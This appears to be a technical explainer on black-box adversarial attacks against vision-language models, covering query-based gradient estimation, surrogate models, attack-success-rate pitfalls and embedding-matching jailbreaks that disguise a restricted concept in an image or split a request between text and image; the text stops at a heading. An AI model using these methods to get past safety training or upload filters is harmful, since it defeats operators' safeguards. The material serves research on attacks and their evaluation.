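# Black-box adversarial attacks on multimodal AI models through queries and image embeddings

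## How a multimodal model reads an image and what an outside attacker can see

A multimodal AI model works with more than one kind of data. The most common type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. An adversarial attack on a VLM deliberately alters the input to make the model fail. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Research on such attacks developed around image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories, and spread to VLMs around 2023, when chat assistants began to accept images. Images suit an attacker because people tend to overlook tiny changes in pixel values, whereas a strange string of words is easy to spot.

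### From pixels to an answer

A user might give a vision-language model (VLM) a photograph of a pineapple and ask, "What fruit is this?" The photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The VLM cuts this grid into small squares called patches. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on images of 224 × 224 pixels, which split into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An image of 448 × 448 pixels splits into 1,024 patches of the same size.

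An image encoder then turns the patches into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the image contains. Images with similar content usually get embeddings that lie close together. The best-known public encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has a second encoder for text, and training moved the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is called the "modality gap". OpenAI released the code and weights, so anyone can run CLIP, inspect it and build on it, as many developers have.

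A language model cannot use CLIP's output directly, because it has its own embeddings for words. A projector converts CLIP's output into embeddings the language model can use. The standard example is LLaVA, an open VLM that joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna (Liu, Li et al., 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). Its projector is a single matrix $W$, which multiplies the encoder's output $Z$ to give $H = W \cdot Z$. The language model receives $H$ as a sequence of "visual tokens", each with as many dimensions as a word embedding. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together. They kept CLIP frozen throughout, so LLaVA's encoder has the same weights as the public version that anyone can download.

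From here on the image is more or less text. In Qwen2.5-VL, a later open model from Alibaba, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a short account of the architecture. The language model attends to the visual tokens and the words of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, compress the whole path into a formula, here with simpler letters:

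$$\text{answer} = f\big([\,W \cdot E(\text{image}),\; T(\text{text})\,]\big)$$

$E$ is the image encoder, $W$ the projector, $T$ the step that embeds the text and $f$ the language model. The formula shows that $f$ never receives the pixels, and much of the later research depends on this. If two images produce the same encoder output, the language model cannot distinguish them, however different they look to a person. Exact equality is a strong condition, though. An encoder such as CLIP produces one summary embedding for the whole image and one vector per patch, and LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Two images may have very similar summary embeddings but less similar patch vectors.

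Some current models depart from LLaVA's design. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, but its developers started from the public encoder SigLIP 2 and trained it further, first by itself and then with the rest of the model, so the public copy differs from the encoder in use. Qwen3-VL also passes features from intermediate layers of the encoder directly into the first layers of the language model, which therefore doesn't rely only on the encoder's final output. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model, and some recent models have no separate encoder at all. Brown and colleagues report that most models still begin with a pretrained encoder, but their controlled comparison found that one trained from scratch did about as well with the same total compute. If developers act on that result,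 fewer closed models will contain a component that outsiders already have.

### Where the restrictions sit

An operator can restrict a VLM at several points along this path. Safety training changes the model's parameters so that it tends to refuse certain requests. An input check, often a separate and smaller model, inspects the image and text before they reach the VLM. An output check examines the answer before the user sees it. A hosted product may combine all of these, while an open model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer may have only the safety training.

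Safety training is particularly weak for images because developers have mostly used written requests to teach language models to refuse. A visual token is a vector that need not match any word, so refusals learned from text may not carry over to images. For example, LLaVA's 158,000 training examples with images were conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, with no category for refusals, and its image encoder received no safety training. Developers have put much more work into image safety since LLaVA, but Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier VLMs in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent conveyed in pictures.

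*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an image, even one unrelated to the request, changed whether some models refused. It covers four hosted models and seven open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). On three open-weight models that ran without a moderation layer, attaching an image did not lead to more refusals of harmless requests. An outside experiment cannot determine whether the hosted products' moderation layers are responsible for the effect, because a refusal looks much the same whichever part of the system produced it. The study therefore claims only that the models rely on a shortcut.

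### Adversarial examples and the three goals of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong or breaks a rule it normally follows. In the classic case the alteration, or perturbation, is too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually state the limit as

$$\lVert x - x_{\text{adv}} \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change. The subscript $p$ fixes how one measures the change. With $p = \infty$ only the largest change to any single colour value counts, so an $\epsilon$ of 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 forbids any value to move by more than four steps. With $p = 2$ the measure is the overall size of the change across the image. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks on classifiers,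 also describe attacks that ignore such limits, for instance by covering one area of the picture with a conspicuous patch.

Papers on VLMs often conflate three goals an attacker may have. Suppose a grocer's AI assistant must never discuss pineapples, and the grocer also blocks uploaded pictures of them.

The attacker may want the model to misdescribe an image, for example by reporting a pine cone where there is a pineapple. *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, demonstrates this kind of attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. NVIDIA's engineers showed the model a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, and it answered "stop". They then used full access to the model to work out a slight change to the pixels, after which it answered "go". The same method could produce "eject", an answer that the designer of a driving system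 would probably not have planned for. These answers are wrong rather than restricted, but a wrong answer could still be dangerous in a vehicle.

A jailbreak instead aims to make the model produce content that its safety restrictions should prevent, such as the pineapple recipe it refuses to give when a customer asks for it directly. The attacker uses the image only to get that content, so it hardly matters whether the model describes the image correctly.

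An attacker may only want to get an image past a filter. The filter may be an ordinary classifier, or it may compare the image's embedding with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. It doesn't have to share any components with the vision-language model behind it.

Success at one of these goals does not imply success at another. An altered image of a pineapple may get past the upload filter, but the VLM may still recognize the pineapple and refuse to discuss it. An attacker may also alter a beach scene so that the VLM mistakes it for a pineapple, and get a refusal for that reason. Showing that a VLM misdescribes an image therefore does not show a jailbreak, and a jailbreak of an open model with no upload filter is weak evidence about a product that has one.

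### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can compute gradients through it. A gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the output would shift if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker can follow the gradient step by step toward an adversarial example. NVIDIA's engineers had this kind of access.

An attacker with partial access has one component, typically a public image encoder, and can compute gradients only through that component. They can see how changing the image changes its embedding, but must guess how the projector and language model will process the new embedding.

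An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers, or prepare an adversarial example on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls. The second approach works only if the example transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't made for.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Mahmood and Rathbun count an attack as black-box if the attacker lacks the model's parameters, even if the attacker knows part of its training data. Shayegani and colleagues describe their attack on LLaVA as black-box, which is true of the language model because they did not use it to prepare their images. But they did use CLIP, which is LLaVA's image encoder. In the terms used here, they had partial access, which is much more than an attacker has against a closed product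 whose encoder is unknown. They reasonably stress that public encoders inside closed systems would lower the barrier for attackers, but how far this holds depends on whether the closed system uses a public encoder unmodified. If the developer has trained the encoder further, as with Qwen3-VL, the attacker's public copy is only a surrogate, and images prepared on it must transfer to the modified encoder for the attack to work.

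### Kinds of feedback

Attackers who query a model also differ in what they get back. Some classifiers return scores, such as 81% pineapple and 12% pine cone, which let an attacker detect small effects. If an alteration lowers the pineapple score from 81% to 80%, the attacker knows that it helped, and with enough such readings can estimate the gradient without seeing it. Other systems return only a label. The label stays "pineapple" through many alterations before it changes, so most single queries reveal little. Mahmood and Rathbun call attacks that use only labels decision-based and treat them as the more restricted case.

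A chat assistant returns free text, which fits neither description well. A reply such as "a spiky tropical fruit on a wooden table" gives more detail than a label but no numerical score, and the attacker has to interpret it. The same query may also get a different reply the next time, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Results on how many queries an attack needs against a classifier that returns scores therefore do not apply directly to a commercial chatbot.

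### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly every study summarizes its findings as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the number of rule-breaking responses under attack divided by the number of responses evaluated. Other studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If an attacker tries each of ten requests ten times and succeeds once per request, the rate is 10% under the first definition and 100% under the second. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes another common variant, which counts a success if any of several versions of the attack works.

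More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, even when the attack itself gets no better. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$ (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

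The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight text-only jailbreak methods against three open-weight language models. One method, which puts requests into less widely spoken languages, scored 96.0% when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. When they examined 50 replies from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Human judges avoid that kind of error but apply their own standards. Shayegani and colleagues had three volunteers label outputs without seeing the inputs. The volunteers agreed closely, which shows that they applied the criterion consistently but not whether another team would have labeled the outputs the same way.

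A success rate also needs a baseline, because some models break their rules without any attack. In the same experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the stricter judge counted the model Vicuna's replies to 12 of 50 unaltered requests as harmful. A well-known gradient-based attack raised this to 17. Reporting only the resulting 34% success rate would overstate the attack's effect, since the increase was five requests.

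Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier finding that attacks succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, on political topics. It argues that the test requests in that category did not really ask for anything the developer's policy forbids. For images, the visibility of the alteration matters too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Curl and colleagues on medical image classifiers in which the success rate did not always correspond to the size of the perturbation or the visible quality of the picture. Rates from two papers are comparable only if most of these choices match, which is rare.

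### Kinds of evidence

The studies on this subject fall into six groups, which differ in what the researcher holds and so in what the results can establish.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher holds | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query experiments | Inputs and outputs | How much can an outsider learn from answers, and for how many queries? | Which component caused the behaviour? |
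| Laboratory attacks with a known encoder | The target's exact image encoder | Can an altered image carry a concept through this encoder into the answer? | Does the image work on a model with another encoder? |
| Transfer studies | Surrogates and a range of targets | How often do attack images work on models they were not made for? | Would they pass the extra checks around a product? |
| Tests on commercial models | Outputs of a hosted product at a certain date | Did this product fail then? | Does it still fail, and which layer stopped the attempts that did not work? |
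| Studies of deployed filters | A filter, or its decisions | Does the filter miss altered images? | What would the model behind it have done? |
| Tests of defences | A defended model and a set of attacks | Does the defence reduce these attacks, and what does it cost ordinary users? | Would it hold against an attacker who knows how it works? |

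## Query experiments on what a model's answers reveal

In computer security, an oracle is any part of a system that lets attackers check how close they are to their goal. It may give only a yes or a no. Some attacks on encrypted web traffic, for example, use only the length of a compressed message. The attacker inserts a guess into the message before the system compresses and encrypts it. If the guess matches part of a secret in the same message, compression removes the repetition and the message comes out slightly shorter. The attacker can then recover the secret piece by piece from the lengths, without decrypting the message. Even a signal that is only weakly correlated with the right answer is enough if attackers can make enough queries.

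A model that answers anyone's queries is an oracle, the term Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used for the image classifiers they attacked in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. An outsider can alter an image slightly, send it in and see whether the answer changes. How much they learn from each query depends on whether the model returns a score, a label or free text.

### Estimating a slope from scores

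Suppose a model takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the score $f = 2a - b$. An attacker who doesn't know the formula sends $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and gets back 1. They raise $a$ by 0.1 and the score rises to 1.2, so the slope for $a$ is $0.2/0.1 = 2$. They put $a$ back, raise $b$ by 0.1 and the score falls to 0.9, so the slope for $b$ is $-1$. With three queries they have recovered the gradient, $(2, -1)$, which a white-box attacker would compute from the model's parameters. To push the score down, they lower $a$ and raise $b$. A real classifier is nonlinear, so its slopes are accurate only near the image where the attacker measured them, and the attacker has to measure again after each move.

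A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient by testing them one by one takes over 150,000 queries. Moving each value both up and down makes the estimate more accurate but doubles the number of queries. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates that one gradient for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

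Chen and colleagues made the attack practical by never computing a whole gradient. Their method, ZOO, measures the slopes of a small random batch of values, adjusts those values and moves on to another batch. It also adds its noise at a coarse resolution and scales it up to fit the image, which leaves about 3,000 values to adjust instead of 268,203. On 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, the attack produced a wrong label 88.9% of the time. A white-box attack on the same classifier always succeeded, with changes about a third as large. Chen and colleagues capped each ZOO attack at 192,000 slope measurements, or about 384,000 queries.

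Forcing a particular wrong label was harder. In the one demonstration on ImageNet, the attack made the classifier report a grand piano instead of a bagel. Going by the reported iteration counts, the label first changed after about 3.9 million queries. The score for "bagel" started at 97%, and at the end "grand piano" ranked first with just over 0.6%. The classifier no longer gave any label a high score, but a system that acts only on the top label would still have acted on "grand piano".

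The attacker can save many more queries by changing the whole image at once. In the toy case, moving $a$ and $b$ up together by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, a slope of 1 along the direction $(1, 1)$. Moving $a$ up and $b$ down raises it by 0.3, a slope of 3 along $(1, -1)$. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,1\cdot(1, 1) + 3\cdot(1, -1)\,\big] = (2, -1),$$

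which is the correct gradient. For an image $x$, the attacker adds and subtracts random patterns $u_1, \dots, u_n$ at a small strength $\sigma$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

This saves nothing with only two inputs, but with 150,528 the attacker can stop after a few dozen patterns and accept a very rough estimate. If $d$ is the number of colour values and the number of patterns $n$ is much smaller, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is around $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 50 patterns that is about 0.018, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The estimate still points slightly the right way on average, so over many steps the small gains add up, while the errors point in random directions and partly cancel.

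Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this kind of estimate, under the name natural evolution strategies, against the same Inception-v3 design. They picked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random wrong label as the target for each, and changed each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The model gave the target label for 99.2% of the photographs, after a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that their method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO, but they did not run the two side by side, partly because ZOO measures the size of a change differently.

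Random search doesn't use gradients. The attacker tries a random change, keeps it if the score moves the right way, and otherwise discards it. The best-known example is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019. Mahmood and Rathbun explain that it adds coloured squares at random positions because the convolutional networks common in image classification are highly sensitive to square changes. On three ImageNet classifiers, it failed less often than four earlier score-based attacks and needed far fewer queries. On two collections of small images, it succeeded about as often as a white-box attack. So, at least on small images, an attacker who can tell only whether a change helped can do nearly as well as one who has the exact gradient.

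### Searching with labels alone

If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to an image don't affect the output. The attacker can still search for a point where the label switches, which lies on the classifier's decision boundary. For example, the attacker can blend a photograph labeled "pineapple" with one labeled "pine cone" in varying proportions. The label changes somewhere between 0% and 100% pine cone. The attacker first queries the half-and-half blend. If the classifier returns "pineapple", the switch lies above 50% pine cone, and otherwise it lies below. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, to about a tenth of a percentage point.

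The resulting image only just counts as a pine cone, but it may look like a double exposure. To make it resemble the original pineapple, the attacker must move along the boundary towards that photograph. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this purpose in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts with a large change that already gives a wrong label, then shrinks the change while keeping the label wrong. They applied it to two classifiers from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, and argued that label-only attacks are the realistic case because most deployed systems reveal neither scores nor parameters.

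Ilyas and colleagues estimated a score from labels alone by making many copies of the current image, adding random noise to each, and counting how many got the label they wanted. Nearly every noisy copy of an image well inside the "pine cone" region keeps that label, but many copies lose it when the image is near the edge. The share of copies with the label changes smoothly enough to serve as a score, though each estimate takes dozens of queries. They also tested an intermediate case in which the classifier returns only the top label and its score. The table gives their results, with costs in the last column based on a price they quoted for a Clarifai image filter in 2018, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

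| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at the quoted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,480 |

Hiding the scores meant the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, but it still worked on 90 of the 100 images in the label-only test. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker stands to gain and on whether anyone notices millions of queries.

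The same team attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. It returned a varying number of labels, and their confidence values did not behave like probabilities. Allowing twice as much change as in the laboratory tests, the team altered a photograph of skiers until the top label was "dog", at 91%, although the list still included "snow", "winter" and "ice". This single example shows that the attack was possible in 2018, but not how often it would succeed.

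Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. Mahmood and Rathbun report that SurFree, from 2020, can produce an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.7 million, because Ilyas and colleagues required a particular wrong label and set a fixed limit on the change to every colour value. SurFree, like the Boundary Attack, starts with an image that already gets a wrong label and uses queries to make the change smaller, so the number of queries depends on how small a change the attacker requires.

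### Training a surrogate on the answers

All of these methods use their queries to attack one image at a time. An attacker can instead train a surrogate model on the target's answers, then compute gradients through the surrogate without querying the target again.

Papernot and colleagues showed how to train a surrogate model with few images and no confidence scores. The attacker collects some images roughly like those the target is meant to classify, asks the target to label them and trains a small network on the results. The attacker then uses that network's gradients to alter each image in the direction that changes the network's answer fastest, has the target label the new versions and trains again. Each round doubles the collection and concentrates it where the surrogate's answers are most sensitive. The choice of images matters, because surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn.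 The surrogate does not have to be especially accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are close to the target's.

The team tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and got back a classifier that they could query but not inspect. It was 94.97% accurate. They trained a surrogate starting from 150 other MNIST digits and used it to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. They trained a second surrogate starting from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds of training, in which they queried MetaMind's classifier for 6,400 labels, this surrogate misclassified a third of the MNIST test digits, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. The team made an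 adversarial example from each of 10,000 digits, so they needed less than one query per example.

These targets were easy because the images were greyscale and measured only 28 × 28 pixels, there were ten possible labels, and any wrong label counted as a success. The alteration could also shift each pixel by 30% of its range, six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues set, although people could still read the digits. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries to 800 and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples. In all these experiments, the researchers attacked classifiers they had set up in their own accounts. The attacks were black-box because the researchers could not see inside the classifiers, but no operator was trying to block them.

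Chen and colleagues compared this surrogate approach with ZOO. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, ZOO succeeded on 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, while the best surrogate attacks reached 26.74% and 11.48%. However, ZOO had access to scores and could make hundreds of thousands of queries for each picture, whereas the surrogate learned from labels alone, and from a few thousand of them at most. The results show that a surrogate trained on so few labels is a poor guide when the attacker needs a particular wrong label, but not how well a surrogate would do with as many queries as ZOO. Chen and colleagues also doubted that the surrogate approach would scale to ImageNet, since the attacker would need a surrogate comparable in size to Inception-v3 and enough labelled images to train it.

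### The attacks under common conditions

Each team chose its own images, limits and targets, so their figures cannot show which method is best. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) rewrote 29 query-based attacks in a common framework and ran them against the same classifiers, with the same images and limits on how much each image could be changed. They also covered 30 attacks that rely on transfer alone. They carried out 14,950 evaluations, counting each combination of attack, target and setting once. Of these, 988 tested attacks that use scores and 630 tested attacks that use only labels. They recorded how often each attack succeeded and how many queries it took.

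The best attacks, whether they used scores or labels, combined queries with a surrogate model. MCG led the score-based attacks, with P-RGF close behind, and CISA led the label-based ones. These attacks estimate the gradient from a surrogate and correct the estimate with queries to the target, so they waste fewer queries on useless directions. Square Attack was the best of the score-based methods that use random search. Zheng and colleagues found that few score-based attacks before 2022 had both raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries, and that the combined methods changed this.

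This ranking assumes that the attacker has a good surrogate. One is easy to find for an ImageNet classifier, since many public models sort photographs into the same 1,000 categories. An attacker facing a company's private filter may have nothing comparable, which makes methods that need no surrogate more relevant.

The benchmark also showed that the number of queries needed can vary widely from the typical count. Every attack failed on some images, mainly those far from the classifier's decision boundary. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer designs with smoother decision boundaries, were harder to attack through queries than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, as are many versions of CLIP's image encoder, but Zheng and colleagues tested it as a classifier, so their result does not establish that a VLM with such an encoder would be equally hard to attack.

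### When the answer is free text

A chat assistant's reply doesn't include a number that an attacker could use to compute a slope. Suppose the grocer's assistant from the earlier example refuses to discuss pineapples, and an attacker wants to know whether slightly changing an uploaded image makes the assistant more likely to give a recipe. The assistant refuses in nearly the same words with either image. The change may have raised the chance of a recipe from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but the attacker can't see this from the replies. If the target were a classifier that returned precise scores, the attacker would have seen the same improvement immediately.

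Free text is more useful to an attacker who wants the model to misdescribe an image, because a change from "a pineapple" to "a spiky brown object" shows progress. Refusals are harder to learn from because they are so alike.

Random choice of words in the model's answers makes slopes even harder to estimate. If each reading in the earlier example, $f = 2a - b$, can be wrong by up to 0.05, then after a step of 0.1 the outsider could compute any slope from 1 to 3 for $a$ and any from −2 to 0 for $b$, so they cannot be sure that $b$ matters. A larger step reduces this error, but it also measures the slope of a curved function less accurately. Averaging repeated readings also reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

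The attacker could also do what Ilyas and colleagues did with labels: send the same image many times and use the share of replies that give the recipe as a score. This works reasonably well if the share is near a half. If the share is 1% for one image and 2% for another, the attacker needs about 1,200 replies for each image to distinguish the difference from chance, taking two standard errors as the threshold. Each comparison also provides information about only one direction out of 150,528.

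With thousands of replies, another model will usually have to judge which ones count as successes, and an attack guided by the judge's scores will also be guided by its mistakes. If the judge counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the search may use up its queries on an image that only makes the model ramble. This criterion gave misleading results in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

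Each query also takes more computation, because a VLM generates its reply token by token, while a classifier runs once. On a commercial service, the attacker pays for every reply, and the operator may notice a long run of nearly identical images and close the account.

### A query attack on three open vision-language models

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) applied gradient estimation to jailbreaks. Its method, ZO-SPSA, belongs to the same family as ZOO and natural evolution strategies. At each step, it tests the whole image with a random pattern added and again with the same pattern subtracted, then moves the image in the direction that worked better. The team attacked InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, three open models from 2023, and gave them no system prompt. They aimed to create a single altered image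 that would make a model comply with many harmful requests, including requests not used to prepare the image.

The researchers judged the replies to 100 test requests by hand and counted 83% as successful attacks on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. They could alter the images without limit, so these figures are weak evidence about changes too small to notice, and the study gives no comparable count for unaltered images. A separate test, which did include that baseline, used 40 requests in four categories, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge and ten repetitions. With an unaltered image, the models complied between 5% and 50.1% of the time, depending on the model and the category. Under the strictest of the three limits on change, the attack raised those rates by 0.4 to 62.5 percentage points. The effect is real but very uneven, and some of the unevenness may be chance because each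 category had only about ten requests.

The study's abstract also reports a 64.18% success rate for images prepared on one model and used on another. This is the share of InstructBLIP's continuations of provocative text snippets that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. Without an attack, the share was 34.2%, and neither figure measures jailbreaks.

Guan and colleagues correctly state that an estimate takes two evaluations however large the image is, but the quality of the estimate falls as the number of colour values grows, and a single random pattern gives a very poor one. Their results reflect this, as the attack took 50,000 iterations to become about as effective as a white-box attack was after 5,000. Each iteration needs two evaluations, so the attack probably used 100,000, although the study elsewhere gives its total budget as 50,000. Longer runs did not reliably help. In one series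 of tests, the share of toxic replies was 54.0% after 10,000 iterations, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000.

Guan and colleagues describe the attack as relying only on inputs and outputs, but the output they used is not the reply that a user sees. At each step they measured how probable the model considered a fixed set of harmful replies that they had written down in advance. In simplified form, the quantity they minimised is

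$$L(x) = -\sum_{i} \log p\,(y_i \mid x, t),$$

where $x$ is the image, $t$ the text of the request and $y_i$ one of the prepared replies. This number changes a little whenever the image changes a little, even while the model is still refusing. It solves the problem of identical refusals because it makes the model's output a score again.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can compute $L$. A chat window shows only the text the model wrote. A developer interface that also reported the probability of each word in the reply would come closer, but when the model refused, those would be the probabilities of the words in the refusal. To obtain $L$, the attacker would need a service that scores any text the user supplies, or one that lets the user force the start of a reply and lists probabilities for the words that could follow. The running times confirm that the attack did not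 work from written replies. MiniGPT-4 took 55 seconds on average to respond to a test request. At that speed, 50,000 replies, one after another, would take about 32 days, but the team prepared its image for that model in 29.5 hours.

A smaller obstacle is that Guan and colleagues measured slopes using changes much smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale of ordinary image files, so saving the image for a normal upload would round those changes away. An attacker could use larger changes, but the slopes would be less accurate. A hosted service may also resize or compress images and run its own filters, none of which the experiment included.

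ZO-SPSA is therefore best compared with the classifier attacks that had full scores. It shows that someone who can read a VLM's probabilities does not need its gradients. This finding has limited importance because a person who can read those probabilities usually has the whole model and could compute the gradients directly. Even then, the method has the practical advantage of using less memory. Guan and colleagues found that it used 16 gigabytes of graphics memory on MiniGPT-4, compared with 32 for the white-box attack.

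The earlier arithmetic suggests that the attack would be much harder for someone who sees only written replies. If each of 50,000 readings took a thousand replies, the attack would need 50 million queries. A better-designed attack would need fewer. The reduction might come from using a model the attacker already has, since the leading methods in BlackboxBench rely mostly on guidance from such a model.

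## Laboratory attacks that match the embedding of a restricted concept

Attackers may already have one part of the target model, such as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, and can compute gradients through it without querying the model. Shayegani and colleagues used this partial access in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. They altered an image until CLIP gave it nearly the same embedding as a picture of a restricted subject, then sent it to the VLM with a vague question about what it showed.

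Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss buses. The attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the encoder represents it much as it would represent a bus. If this works, the language model receives an embedding close to that of a bus, even though a person looking at the image doesn't see one.

### Why different images can share an embedding

A toy encoder that reads four pixels and adds them in pairs can give two different images the same embedding. A picture of a bus with the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) has the embedding (1, 1), because 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The image (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2) also has the embedding (1, 1), although it is dark wherever the bus picture is bright.

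Now let the photograph of the dog be (0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2), with the embedding (1, 0.7). Raising only the third pixel, by 0.3, gives the bus's embedding, (1, 1). If no pixel may change by more than 0.15, the attacker can still reach (1, 1) by raising the third and fourth pixels by 0.15 each. With a limit of 0.1, the closest they can get is (1, 0.9). Spreading the change over more pixels makes each change smaller. A real encoder reads hundreds of thousands of colour values, so changes that are hard to see in any one value can add up to a large shift in the embedding, unless the developer has trained the encoder to resist this.

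CLIP's summary embedding describes several hundred thousand colour values with fewer than a thousand numbers, so some different images must have the same embedding. But LLaVA reads CLIP's patch vectors instead. The version of CLIP that Shayegani and colleagues used against LLaVA cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches and describes each with 1,024 numbers. That makes 589,824 numbers for an image with only 338,688 colour values, so counting doesn't prove that two different-looking images can share all their patch vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can match the vectors closely enough to mislead the language model.

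### The objective

The attacker looks for the altered image whose embedding is closest to the target embedding, within a limit on how much the image may change:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert E(x') - z \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the photograph of the dog, $x'$ a candidate alteration of it, $E$ the image encoder, $z$ the target embedding (that of the bus) and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any colour value. The attacker computes the gradient of the distance through the encoder and changes the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance.

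This formula includes neither the language model nor its replies. Unlike Guan and colleagues' query attack, matching embeddings does not require the probabilities of prepared replies, so the attacker can prepare the image even if the model always gives the same refusal. Shayegani and colleagues report that making one image usually took 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The attacker can reuse the image with many different questions, because they did not use any particular reply to make it.

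However, the attacker controls only what the model detects in the image. If the model recognises the bus but still refuses, the formula doesn't indicate what to change.

Shayegani and colleagues stated the limit more loosely than the formula above. For example, they said the altered image should not look like the target, but their published algorithm enforces no numerical bound. They could start from a blank or random image as well as from a photograph. Their results are therefore evidence that an image can hide a concept, but weak evidence that an invisible change to an ordinary photo would do the same.

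### Splitting a request between text and image

If a user types "How do I start a bus?", the assistant from the example recognises a restricted subject and refuses. If the user instead types "How do I start this?" and attaches an image of a bus, the restricted subject appears only in the image, where refusals learned from text may not apply. The model can still combine the text and the image, since its developers trained it to answer questions about pictures.

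Shayegani and colleagues conjecture that the language model takes the image's embedding as the subject of the vague question, and so answers a request it would have refused in writing. In their conference slides, they argue more generally that safety training is too simple to generalise, and that it fails to cover abilities such as understanding other languages and encoded text.

The attack works only if the model answers the split request and the altered image conveys the concept. If nobody inspects the image, the attacker only needs to split the request, because a plain photograph of a bus would supply the subject just as well. Matching embeddings disguises the subject, which matters when a filter or a person checks uploads.

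### The experiment

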